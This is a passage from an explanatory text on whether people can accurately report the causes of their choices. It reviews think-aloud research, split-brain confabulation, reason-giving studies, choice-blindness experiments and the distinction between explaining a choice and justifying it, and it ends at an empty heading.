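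Newell and Shanks's main example of an irrelevant question is the one about the stockings' position. Shoppers mostly looked at the pairs from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the previous one and prefers the new pair unless it seems worse. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. On this account, which Smith and Miller had already suggested, she is right to say that she chose by quality, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

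The rule can't fully explain the choices, because if every shopper had followed it, they would all have chosen the same pair. No one asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way, either. More importantly, the woman viewing flats would be mistaken if she said that she would have picked the same one whatever the order. The shoppers who denied that position could have had an effect seem to have made the same mistake, even if they were thinking only about quality.

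### What the commentators said

The journal published the review with replies from other researchers. Some welcomed it, while others, including Dijksterhuis and colleagues and Evans, asked why a decision should count as conscious until somebody proves otherwise. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, answered that beliefs people can report pass the usual tests for a cause. For example, a man who believes that a switch controls a light will press it to turn the light on, but he stops if someone tells him that the switch is disconnected. Shanks and Newell said that there is no agreed example of this kind for a state that people can't report.

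Unawareness is hard to establish partly because the claim rests on a failure to find something. Uhlmann took up this issue in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*. Subjects who do not report an influence may be unaware of it, or the experimenter's measure may be too crude. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that the evidence is only as good as the measure of what people can report, but thought that the review understated how much evidence there is. They also pointed out that researchers hoping to demonstrate an unconscious influence have an incentive to find an effect on behaviour and none on reports. Mistakenly detecting an effect on behaviour and failing to detect awareness would both help to produce that result.

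Ogilvie and Carruthers raised the opposite possibility, that an accurate report might give a false impression of awareness. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people repeatedly draw cards from four decks, some of which pay better in the long run. Players in one study rated the decks accurately, which seemed to show that they were choosing knowingly. But they could have based their ratings on their feelings about the decks, and the knowledge they expressed might have played no part in their choices.

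Shanks and Newell thought the evidence was against this in the gambling task, but they accepted the general point that people may construct an explanation after they have decided, and that it is hard to show that the knowledge in a report caused the decision. They suggested checking whether choices correlate better with what people say than with their emotional reactions. That would help rule out feelings as the real cause, but it would not rule out an explanation that people had worked out afterward from their own choices, which would fit those choices very well.

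## Thinking aloud: Ericsson and Simon on when reports can be trusted

People who explain a decision afterwards may be inferring their reasons from the decision. One way to avoid this is to record them thinking aloud while they decide. John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, rejected introspection, but in 1920 he published an analysis of what a subject said while thinking aloud. Researchers on problem solving later used the method, though many psychologists distrusted it as another kind of introspection.

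Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, objected to treating all verbal reports alike. Psychologists who record what people say need a theory of how people come to say it, just as physicists who weigh things need at least a rough theory of how a balance works. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts which reports will be accurate. They later expanded it into a book, *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993).

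### What people can report

The theory relies on a model of memory that most cognitive psychologists accepted in 1980. Short-term memory holds only a few familiar items, perhaps four, which the person is attending to or has just attended to. New items soon replace them. Long-term memory holds far more, but storing something there takes time and retrieving it takes effort.

People can report what is in short-term memory. They can also report an earlier thought if they can still retrieve it from long-term memory. They can only guess at anything they have forgotten or never attended to.

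Much of what the mind does never enters short-term memory. We recognise a friend's face without attending to the features that distinguish it, because recognition takes a fraction of a second and only its result enters short-term memory. Practice can also make a process automatic, so a beginner may be able to report steps that an expert cannot.

Mental arithmetic shows what people can and can't report. *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement* (Ericsson, 1987) gives a transcript of a person multiplying 36 by 24 aloud. Most of the transcript appears below, next to some of what the speaker left out.

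| Spoken | Not spoken |
|---|---|
| "4 times 6 is 24", "4", "carry the 2" | How 24 came to mind |
| "4 times 3 is 12", "14", "144" | Adding the carried 2 to 12 |
| "0", "2 times 6 is 12", "2", "carry the 1" | Why the second line needs a 0 |
| "2 times 3 is 6", "7", "720" | Adding the carried 1 to 6 |
| "144 plus 72", "6", "864" | That the 72 stands for 720 |

The speaker could not have reported how 4 times 6 produced 24, because the answer came straight from long-term memory. The speaker may have done the missing additions automatically, or thought "plus 2" too briefly to say it. A listener can still fill them in, since there are few sensible ways to get from 12 to 14, but could not fill in gaps as confidently if Clara were choosing her lunch aloud.

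### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words, as the person doing the multiplication mostly did. At Level 2, they must first put their thoughts into words. If Clara pictures a steaming bowl, for example, she must find words for the picture. Doing so may slow her down, and she may fall silent when the choice gets difficult, but it should not change what she thinks next.

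At Level 3, people filter or explain their thoughts. A driver asked to report every hazard must keep checking whether what he notices counts as one. If an interviewer asks Clara to justify each step of her choice, she may think of reasons that would not otherwise have occurred to her.

People easily slip from voicing their thoughts into explaining them, especially students who are used to showing a class how they solved a problem. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, therefore recommend that participants first practise thinking aloud on a problem such as multiplying 24 by 36. A good transcript is full of fragments because the speaker is not trying to make sense to anyone.

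People give concurrent reports during a task and retrospective reports afterwards. Ericsson expects a retrospective report to be fairly complete if the task took about 5 to 30 seconds and the person reports straight away. For longer tasks, thinking aloud gives more detail.

The wording of the question matters too. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether somebody solved a puzzle by aiming for a particular intermediate position. A "yes" to "Did you aim for this position?" is weak evidence, because the person could have said it without remembering anything. If he mentions the position unprompted while recounting what he did, that is much better evidence. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages him to come up with a theory of his own behaviour.

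In a 1965 experiment by Ragnar Rommetveit and Steinar Kvale, children played a wheel-of-fortune game in which patterns signalled a win or a loss. One boy had learned to anticipate the result, but when the experimenters asked how the patterns differed, he said he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a wrong description. Ericsson and Simon attribute the mistake to his not having the information in memory, as his first answer had correctly indicated.

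### Another reading of the 1977 evidence

On this theory, many of the subjects Nisbett and Wilson described had little chance of answering correctly from memory. For example, the subjects in the shock experiment had never compared themselves with others, so they could not remember why they had taken more shock than average. The insomniacs had to explain whole nights of sleep after a long delay.

Ericsson gives the simpler example of asking people to name a word beginning with "a". Many say "apple" and report only that it came to them. When asked why they chose it, they may suggest that they learned the alphabet that way. Ericsson agrees with Nisbett and Wilson that such a guess is no better than a guess about somebody else's reasons. The students who explained why they had said "Tide" may also have been guessing.

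Ericsson and Simon accept most of the findings but reject the general distrust of verbal reports that many readers took from them. They point out that even in Maier's two-cord experiment, every subject who recalled reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint.

Their reading explains some of the studies better than others. Delay can't be the main problem in the word-pair experiment, because the students explained their answers immediately and could still recall the pairs. Ericsson and Simon also admitted that the studies contained little information about what subjects had attended to, so they could only speculate. This leaves their theory open to the same objection that Smith and Miller had made to Nisbett and Wilson's theory. If researchers infer from a subject's failure to report something that he never attended to it, no such failure can count against the theory.

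Experiments in which people report while they work provide a better test. In one that William Verplanck ran with Stuart Oskamp and described in 1962, people sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, subjects put 71.8 per cent of the cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4 per cent of trials, so they seemed to know more than they could state.

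Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell showed in 1963 that guessing could explain the gap. A person who does not know the rule still picks the right pile half the time. If *k* is the share of trials on which subjects knew where the card went, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.718, so *k* = 0.436, slightly less than the share on which they stated a suitable rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, subjects put the card where their stated rule said it should go on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

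Agreement this close makes it hard to dismiss concurrent reports as idle talk. However, stating a rule and then following it is easier than explaining a feeling, and doing so doesn't show that people know how they arrived at the rule.

### Whether talking changes the thinking

Concurrent reports would be of little use if talking made people think differently. In 1973 Karpf gave 40 people problems to solve aloud and 20 others the same problems to solve silently. In each problem, they had to work out which feature, such as size or colour, determined the correct letter in a pair. People in the two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who talked took about 50 per cent longer.

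Explaining had a different effect in a 1962 experiment by Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith. Subjects practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs, and some had to give a reason for every move. Those subjects later solved a harder version in fewer moves and less time than the others.

In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who did the same task silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which was indistinguishable from zero and remained so when they allowed for differences such as whether the task was mainly visual. If the two groups were the same size and half of all the people succeeded, a correlation of −.03 would mean that 48.5 per cent of those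 thinking aloud succeeded, against 51.5 per cent of those working silently.

People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did significantly better than silent ones. All the methods tended to make people slower.

This strongly supports separating thinking aloud from explaining, and it draws on far more evidence than Ericsson and Simon had in 1980. However, one of the three analysts was an author of the theory, and the result depends on sorting the studies correctly by the instructions subjects received. Equal performance also does not prove that the thoughts were the same, since people can reach the same answer in different ways.

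Thinking aloud can also affect particular groups even when its average effect is near zero. *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) tested 30 younger and 31 older adults and found that thinking aloud improved the older adults' scores on a short visual-pattern reasoning test. The sample was small, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Putting things into words can sometimes do harm, as when describing a face makes it harder to recognise later. Ericsson (2002) attributes such effects to instructions that require a description, rather than to thinking aloud freely. This explanation fits the theory, as does evidence that analysing one's reasons can change one's preferences. But some researchers have also reported that thinking aloud impairs performance on problems that people solve by sudden insight, so it may not be harmless in every task.

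### A full transcript without the cause

Even if Clara voiced every thought without changing any of them, she might not reveal why she ordered soup. Suppose she says, "Soup looks good, it's cold out, I'll have that." The photograph may have made soup look good, or she may have liked the idea already, and we couldn't tell which from what she said.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon noted that, under their own model, people can report exactly these things. In their view, any remaining disagreement is about whether people are aware of the thought processes themselves.

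This leaves the causal explanation to the researcher. The café could ask customers given each version of the menu to think aloud while they choose. If those who see the photograph mention soup earlier and say more about how it looks, the researcher has evidence about how the photograph works that a count of orders couldn't provide, even though no customer has explained it. The researcher would still need to compare the two groups.

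*Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) shows how useful think-aloud reports can be. In two studies, 201 people thought aloud while answering verbal questions designed to tempt them into a wrong answer. People voiced reflection for most of their correct answers but not all, although psychologists usually assume that people who get such questions right have reflected. This difference would not have been visible from test scores alone, though some people may have reflected without saying so.

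### Sampling single moments

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt avoids causal questions. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, people go about their day wearing an earpiece that beeps at unpredictable times. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it. An interviewer later goes through the notes with them and helps them describe each moment, without asking whether it was typical.

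Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, argues that the 1977 criticism does not apply to such reports. He interrupts, forewarns and coaches people, and Nisbett and Wilson had exempted such procedures from their conclusions. He seems right, but his method escapes their criticism because it does not address their question, which was whether people can report the causes of their judgments. If the café beeped Clara as she ordered, she might report a picture of soup in her mind, but not whether the menu had caused it.

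Hurlburt is also sceptical of thinking aloud. His subjects sometimes needed 30 minutes to describe one second of experience. They often reported experiencing several things at once, such as words together with a mental picture, and speech can convey only one thing at a time. This is a good reason to doubt that a transcript captures everything, and Ericsson and Simon describe such transcripts as relatively incomplete. But Hurlburt assumes that his subjects' reports are accurate, and people questioned for half an hour about one second might add details that were never there. He accepts that escaping the criticism does not make his method accurate.

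Researchers usually have no objective way to check these descriptions. They have more evidence in studies of mind-wandering, which interrupt people during a task and ask whether they were thinking about the task. Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, review evidence that the answers are informative. People make more errors, and their reaction times vary more, just before they report that their minds had wandered. The reports also correlate with changes in pupil size and brain activity, which people could hardly use to work out their answers.

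Yet these reports can also involve inference. In one study that Kane and colleagues describe, people had to respond to some signals and hold back at others, and mistakes were common and obvious when they had to hold back. They reported more mind-wandering when they were asked about it after a signal to hold back than after a signal to respond. Their minds should have wandered about equally often before either kind of signal, since they did not know which was coming. Some of them had probably noticed a mistake and concluded that they had not been paying attention.

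## Explaining choices that were altered or never made

When people notice a mistake and conclude that their minds had wandered, they may well be right, so it is hard to tell whether they inferred this or remembered it. A false explanation is more revealing if the person could not have remembered the true cause. Researchers have collected such explanations from patients whose surgery kept information about the cause from reaching the half of the brain that speaks. They have also used sleight of hand to get ordinary people to explain choices they never made.

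### A shovel for the chicken coop

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. After this operation, a picture shown briefly on the left of the patient's field of view reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. Speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere. The patient may therefore say he saw nothing, yet point with his left hand to something related to the picture.

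The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed one such patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he replied, "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken" (quoted in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*). He then said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes this answer as a plausible story based on background knowledge.

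Another patient could read with his right hemisphere. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he stood up when the experimenter presented the words "stand up" on his left, and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch." The review *Split-Brain* describes a patient, Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat in response to the word "Texas", though his comments showed he had no idea why.

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that makes sense of whatever the person does. The patients' answers also fit Nisbett and Wilson's account. A man who finds himself standing gives a common reason for standing up, as a stranger watching him might. He answers without apparent effort, so giving an explanation easily is poor evidence that a person observed the cause.

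It is less clear what these cases imply about intact brains. In healthy people, as *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* notes, information passes from the right hemisphere to the left, so someone who chose a shovel because of the snow could normally say so. The patients were few, and some of their brains may have reorganised. Half of the first patient's answer was also correct, since he did choose the chicken because of the claw, which he could see and remember. He gave the true reason and the false one with equal ease, but he may have arrived at them differently.

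### When giving reasons changes a preference

Timothy Wilson and his colleagues later suspected that the plausible reasons people come up with for a preference can change it. In an experiment for *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams that trained experts had already assessed. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and others why they had chosen their university subject.

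The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated .55 with those of the experts, but the correlation was only .11 among students who had given reasons (*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, The MIT Press Reader, extracted from Newell and Shanks's book *Open Minded*).

Wilson and Schooler found something similar when 243 students chose university courses. Students who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. So did students who evaluated every feature of every course, which suggests that close scrutiny can have this effect even when people aren't asked for their reasons.

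A student can disagree with an expert about jam without being mistaken, since their tastes may differ. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. About half the students, chosen at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans.

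The experimenter threw the written reasons into a bin, which should have reduced any pressure on students to make their ratings match them. She left each student alone to rate the posters and, later, to pick one to take home. An average of 25 days later, another experimenter phoned 40 of the students and asked, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up and how much they liked it.

| | Gave reasons | Control group |
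|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the two art posters (1 to 9) | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Average liking for the three humorous posters (1 to 9) | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Students who took home an art poster | 14 of 22 | 20 of 21 |
| Later satisfaction (overall average about 0) | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words and sounds plausible, even if it had little to do with their first reaction. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat clinging to a rope than what is good about a Monet. On their account, a student who has listed several good points of the cat poster decides that she must like it and takes it home. A few weeks later she has forgotten the list, reacts to the poster as she normally would, and wishes she had taken the Monet.

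The reasons fit this account. On average, students gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. The attitude their reasons implied correlated .93 with their ratings. Giving reasons must have changed some students' attitudes, because the control group, who wrote no reasons, felt differently about the posters. The correlation alone could not show this, since students might simply have written down reasons for what they already felt. The change seemed greater among students who had taken few art courses, though the sample was too small to be sure.

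The later regret fits this explanation less well. If students regretted their choice because their reasons had misled them, those who gave reasons but still took an art poster should have been as satisfied as control students who took one. But they averaged −0.10 on satisfaction, against 0.23 for the control students. These groups had only 14 and 19 students, who had sorted themselves by their choice of poster, so the difference may mean little.

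Newell and Shanks, writing in The MIT Press Reader, also object that most students in the jam experiment tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have partly forgotten the earlier ones. In a first version, five students gave their reasons immediately after each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Five students are too few to prove anything, but the delay may explain part of the result.

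None of these studies tested whether the reasons were accurate, because the experimenters did not vary the features of the jams, courses or posters. Someone who talks herself into liking a cat poster because it is funny may then be right about why she likes it. But a market researcher who asks people "why" before recording their preference may change that preference.

### The wrong photograph

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to make people explain a choice they had not made. An experimenter showed each participant 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. He then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

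In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time. Including the switches they later said they had noticed, the total was no more than 26 per cent. In most cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected.

Some of these explanations must have been false. Suppose a man chooses a photograph of a woman without earrings, is handed one of a woman with earrings, and says he chose her because he likes earrings. He cannot be reporting what attracted him to the first face. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some participants gave reasons that were true only of the face they had not chosen. Others mentioned features missing from the photograph in their hands, so they may have been remembering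 the face they had chosen.

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of switched choices did not differ significantly from explanations of real ones in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. If people explained their real choices by recalling what had caused them, one might expect those explanations to sound more certain or contain more detail.

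Explanations can sound alike and still come from different sources. Suppose Clara orders soup, but the waiter brings a sandwich and asks why she ordered it. She may say that she wanted something quick. If he had brought the soup, she might have said just as fluently that she was cold, and she might have remembered thinking so when she ordered. People who explain a choice they never made cannot be recalling its cause. Their explanations show that a confident, detailed account can be false and that an interviewer may be unable to tell, but not that people never recall the causes of their real choices.

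Sagana and her colleagues concluded that poor memory, such as forgetting which face one had chosen, is not enough to produce choice blindness. Some people may also come to prefer the option they rejected. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that earlier studies found that people liked the rejected option more immediately after a switch. Something similar happened with the posters, though other studies of choice blindness have not found this change.

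### Grapefruit instead of cinnamon-apple

Choosing between strangers' faces is an odd task, and the faces may be hard to describe or remember. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tried the method on 180 shoppers at a supermarket in Lund, Sweden. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas, and said which of each pair was better. The jars had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle. For either the jam or the tea, an experimenter secretly turned the jars upside down, so the shoppers were given the other one when they thought they were trying their favourite again and explained their choice.

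Shoppers objected to about 14 per cent of the switches on the spot. They said afterwards that they had noticed another 6 or 7 per cent. In about 12 per cent, they remarked only that the sample tasted or smelled different the second time, for example stronger or sweeter. Counting all of these, they detected about a third of the switches. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jams, they detected fewer than half.

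The shoppers could apparently tell the products apart, since they rated doing so as easy, at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. But people can taste the difference between two jams without much preferring either. Shoppers who detected a jam switch had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed it, which suggests that some of those who missed it had only a slight preference. There was no such difference for tea.

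Hall and colleagues doubted that shoppers had noticed the trick but kept quiet, because it isn't awkward to say that a second spoonful tastes different. They also explained the trick before asking one last time whether the shopper had noticed it, which should have encouraged people to say yes. This makes it less likely that many shoppers noticed and kept quiet, though a shopper who had just praised the wrong jam might have been embarrassed to admit that she knew.

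One unexpected result leaves some room for this possibility. The experimenters had promised half of the shoppers the product they chose, expecting this to make them pay more attention. But these shoppers detected only 20 per cent of the tea switches, while those promised nothing detected 46 per cent. Perhaps people who expect a present are less willing to complain. Hall and colleagues thought it more likely that some of the shoppers promised nothing had claimed to notice when they had not.

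We cannot tell from either explanation how people would respond to a switch that mattered more to them. Hall and colleagues accept that everyone would notice if a stranger replaced the person they had just married. In a study cited in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), children who chose between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 per cent of the switches.

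### Opinions turned around

People also accept altered answers to questions about their political and moral opinions, which should matter more to them than jam. In Sweden, researchers secretly changed people's answers to a political survey before an election, and some participants then changed how they intended to vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Argentina before the second round of the 2015 presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017).

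Three trained magicians approached people in Buenos Aires and asked them how far they agreed with 12 political statements. As each person filled in the questionnaire, the magician prepared another copy with some of the answers reversed, then swapped the two. The 56 participants had to justify 131 reversed answers, and noticed that something was wrong with 53 of them, or 40 per cent. When they noticed, they assumed they had made a mistake, and nobody suspected a trick.

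The magician then added up the answers, which now seemed to favour the candidate the participant opposed. Nobody who had said they would vote for one of the candidates changed their mind. Evidently, people can defend an opinion they never gave without it affecting their vote.

Another 3,106 people completed an online version. The survey program showed each participant four of their own answers, and for most participants it had moved two of these just past the midpoint. Someone who had completely agreed with a statement would appear to disagree slightly. Participants said how confident they were in each answer and whether they wanted to change it.

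Participants left 55 per cent of the altered answers as they were. They asked to change the rest, but not always because they had detected the alteration, since they also asked to change about 7 per cent of the unaltered answers. They corrected about a quarter of the altered answers on which their original opinion had been weak, and far more where it had been strong. They recognised altered answers best on the issues that mattered most to their side. Government supporters were especially likely to correct answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition voters were especially likely to correct answers about corruption.

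Rieznik and colleagues also looked at the 816 participants who corrected neither of their altered answers. Of these, 60 per cent were less confident in both altered answers than in either of the others. This would happen by chance only about one time in six. Average confidence in altered answers that people left alone was 74 out of 100, against 80 for genuine answers of similar strength. So the lower confidence doesn't seem to be due only to the altered answers all being close to the midpoint, where people tend to be less confident.

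Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception". That goes beyond the evidence, which shows only that these participants did not ask to change the answer. A participant might have thought an answer looked odd, given it a lower confidence rating and moved on. The online version didn't ask for explanations, so it shows how readily people accept altered answers but not how they account for them.

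The supermarket study had found no drop in confidence after undetected switches, but it was probably too small to find one of this size. A gap of 6 points out of 100 would be about 0.6 on the shoppers' ten-point scale. Their ratings typically varied by more than two points, and the comparison included only about 140 trials for each product.

### Noticing without saying so

Detection also depends on how researchers question people. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues reported in 2013 that more participants detected a switch when an interviewer guided them through a careful description of their choice. This suggests that people can recall more about their choices than they report when simply asked why. It does not show that they can observe what caused the choice, because the description should help them remember which face they chose, and that alone would help them notice the switch.

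More recently, Grassi and colleagues tested whether people who don't mention a switch have really failed to notice it. In their first experiment, 41 people in Tübingen, Germany, looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the more beautiful picture in each. For eight of the pairs, the researchers then showed them the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick, showed participants all 30 pairs again, and asked which ones had involved a switch.

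Participants had mentioned 56 per cent of the switches at the time, but later correctly identified 84 per cent. They identified 115 of the 138 switches they had not mentioned. On average, each participant wrongly picked fewer than one pair that had not involved a switch. The first switch is particularly informative because no earlier switch could have made participants suspicious. Only 10 of the 41 participants mentioned it at the time, but 31 identified it afterwards.

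Some may have worked out the answer only after hearing about the trick. If a participant remembered having to explain a picture she now found less attractive than the other, she could guess that the computer had switched them. But 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the changes when the researchers asked, before revealing the trick, whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment.

Pupils widen when people are surprised. On average, participants' pupils widened more after a switch than when the participants saw the picture they had really chosen, even when they did not mention the switch. However, a wider pupil does not show that someone consciously noticed the switch, so the spoken answers are stronger evidence of whether they did.

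The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, which were more like those in the 2005 study. Participants mentioned 60 per cent of the switches at the time, but afterwards identified only 20 of the 68 they had not mentioned. They also failed to identify nearly half of the switches they had mentioned, perhaps because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so these results do not prove that they had missed the other 48.

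These experiments also differ from the original in other ways. Someone who sees the wrong picture on a screen can assume she pressed the wrong key, but someone holding a photograph might have to doubt her memory or accuse the experimenter of cheating. There were also eight switches per person instead of three, which made the trick easier to spot. Grassi and colleagues think people probably keep quiet in card-trick experiments as well, but they did not test this.

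In the first Tübingen choice-blindness experiment, ten people never mentioned a switch while the experiment was going on, but afterwards they identified, on average, nearly seven of the eight switches. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If these reports are right, some of the explanations in choice-blindness experiments were not confabulations, because the participants knew they had not chosen the picture and said something in its favour because the experimenter had asked.

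## Reporting a cause or giving a justification: what the answers were answers to

The shoppers in the stocking study may have been answering a different question from the one psychologists scored them on, as may the people in Tübingen who said they had simply given reasons for the picture on the screen. "Why did you choose these?" can mean "What caused you to choose them?" or "What is good about them?", and an answer to the second question is a justification.

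The interview made the second meaning natural. The interviewers first asked shoppers which pair had the best quality, then asked for reasons. If you have just told a stranger that one pair is the best, you will probably take "why?" as a request to back up your opinion, and a pair's place on the table is not evidence of its quality.

### Three shoppers with the same answer

In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2017) imagines three shoppers who choose the stockings on the far right and explain their choice by saying the stockings were the brightest. Sylvia believes they are the brightest and chooses them for that reason. Roberto chooses them because of their position but doesn't know this. When the interviewer asks why he chose them, he says they were the brightest and comes to believe it. Swati also chooses them because of their position, but she thinks the interviewer wants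 a justification, so she mentions a feature that generally makes stockings worth choosing.

| | What led to the choice | What the answer is meant to do | What is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sylvia | She thought the pair was the brightest | Explain the choice | The pair was not brighter |
| Roberto | Position | Explain the choice | The pair was not brighter, and brightness did not lead him to choose it |
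| Swati | Position | Justify the choice | The pair was not brighter |

Only Roberto gives a false account of what led to his choice, and only he is confabulating. Bortolotti cites Constantine Sandis, a philosopher of action, for the point that Swati's reasons need not be the ones that motivated her.

Sylvia's case shows that the reason a person acts on can have a cause of its own. Bortolotti suggests that a pair's position might make it stand out, and that one shopper experiences this as brightness and another as softness. Sylvia would then be right that she chose the pair for its brightness, but she would not know why it looked bright.

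Bortolotti still finds some fault with Swati. Brightness is a poor justification for choosing one of four identical pairs, and when people choose rationally, the reasons that motivate them should at least partly match the reasons they think are good. Bortolotti allows that some of the real shoppers may have been like Sylvia or Swati, but she assumes, with Nisbett and Wilson, that most were like Roberto. She presents this as the most plausible interpretation and does not claim that the study established it.

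### What would tell them apart

All three shoppers took the pair on the far right, said it was the brightest and, if asked, would probably deny that its position had mattered. To tell them apart, an experimenter would also need to know when the belief about brightness arose and what each shopper thought the question meant.

She could first ask some people to rate how bright each pair looked before anyone mentioned choosing. If they rated the far-right pair higher, position was changing how the stockings looked, and some shoppers could be like Sylvia. She could then let other people choose, ask a random half of them why, and have all of them rate the pairs. If only those who had explained their choice rated the chosen pair as brighter, the belief probably came from explaining the choice, as Roberto's did.

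These ratings would not separate Roberto from Swati, because Bortolotti supposes that Swati also ends up believing what she says. The experimenter could separate them by asking some shoppers, "What led you to pick this pair, even if it isn't a good reason?" and others, "What is good about this pair?" Roberto would mention brightness in both cases, while Swati might mention it only in the second. If the wording made little difference, it would be hard to argue that the shoppers had merely misunderstood the question.

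Nisbett and Wilson did none of this. If position influenced the shoppers, their first answers were incomplete, but the study cannot show how many shoppers were confabulating.

The nightgowns, which most of the shoppers chose among, make this harder still because they really did differ. Bortolotti imagines one of these shoppers, Freya, who chooses a nightgown because it is on her right, without realizing it, and says she chose it because it is softer. The nightgown is in fact softer. Her answer is wrong as an explanation of her choice, and Bortolotti counts it as confabulation, though a less harmful kind because Freya has acquired no false belief about the nightgown. But if Freya meant to justify her choice, she made no mistake.

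The direct question about position is more revealing. Suppose position made the far-right pair look brighter to Sylvia. Her answer, "It looked brighter", is then true but incomplete, because she would have chosen a different pair if this one had been on the left. If she also says that position had no effect, she is wrong. The same goes for Roberto and Swati.

Perhaps Swati hears this question as another request for a justification, and means that nobody should judge stockings by where they lie on a table. The worried glances that Nisbett and Wilson describe would fit this reading. But the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, and she could have answered that position was a silly reason but might have swayed her anyway. So the ambiguity of "why" excuses much of what the shoppers said unprompted, but it hardly excuses their denials.

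### When the question asks for a justification

In other research, the question is more clearly a request for a justification. Bortolotti discusses a study in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was wrong but struggled to say why. Some said the couple might have a baby or that their relationship would suffer, although the story rules out both. Haidt concluded that a feeling of disgust had caused the judgment, and that people did not know this.

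But "Why was it wrong?" is a question about incest, not about the person answering. Someone who mentions the risk of a baby may be offering a bad argument without claiming that the risk caused his opinion. Bortolotti also accepts that, on some views of morality, incest is wrong because it breaks a rule, so someone who can't point to any harm hasn't thereby failed to explain why it is wrong.

She finds better evidence in a study by Simone Schnall and colleagues, who put people in a room with a bad smell or a dirty desk and asked them to judge other people's actions. The disgusting surroundings made their judgments harsher without their being aware of it. A smell in the room cannot justify a moral judgment about somebody else, so here the cause of the judgment differs from its justification. As with the pill experiments, the argument depends on the effect being real.

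For some decisions it matters little which of the three shoppers the person resembles. Bortolotti imagines a company director who hires Tim over Arya because of a bias she doesn't know she has. The director says that Tim was more confident and experienced, though the two candidates performed equally well and had equal experience. Like Roberto, she may have invented these reasons when asked. Or the bias may have made Arya seem less confident in the interview, in which case the director resembles Sylvia and sincerely reports what she thought at the time. Either way, Arya lost the job because of the bias. A company that wants to know whether it hires fairly would learn more by sending its managers identical CVs under different names than by asking them for their reasons.

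### Why people don't say "I don't know"

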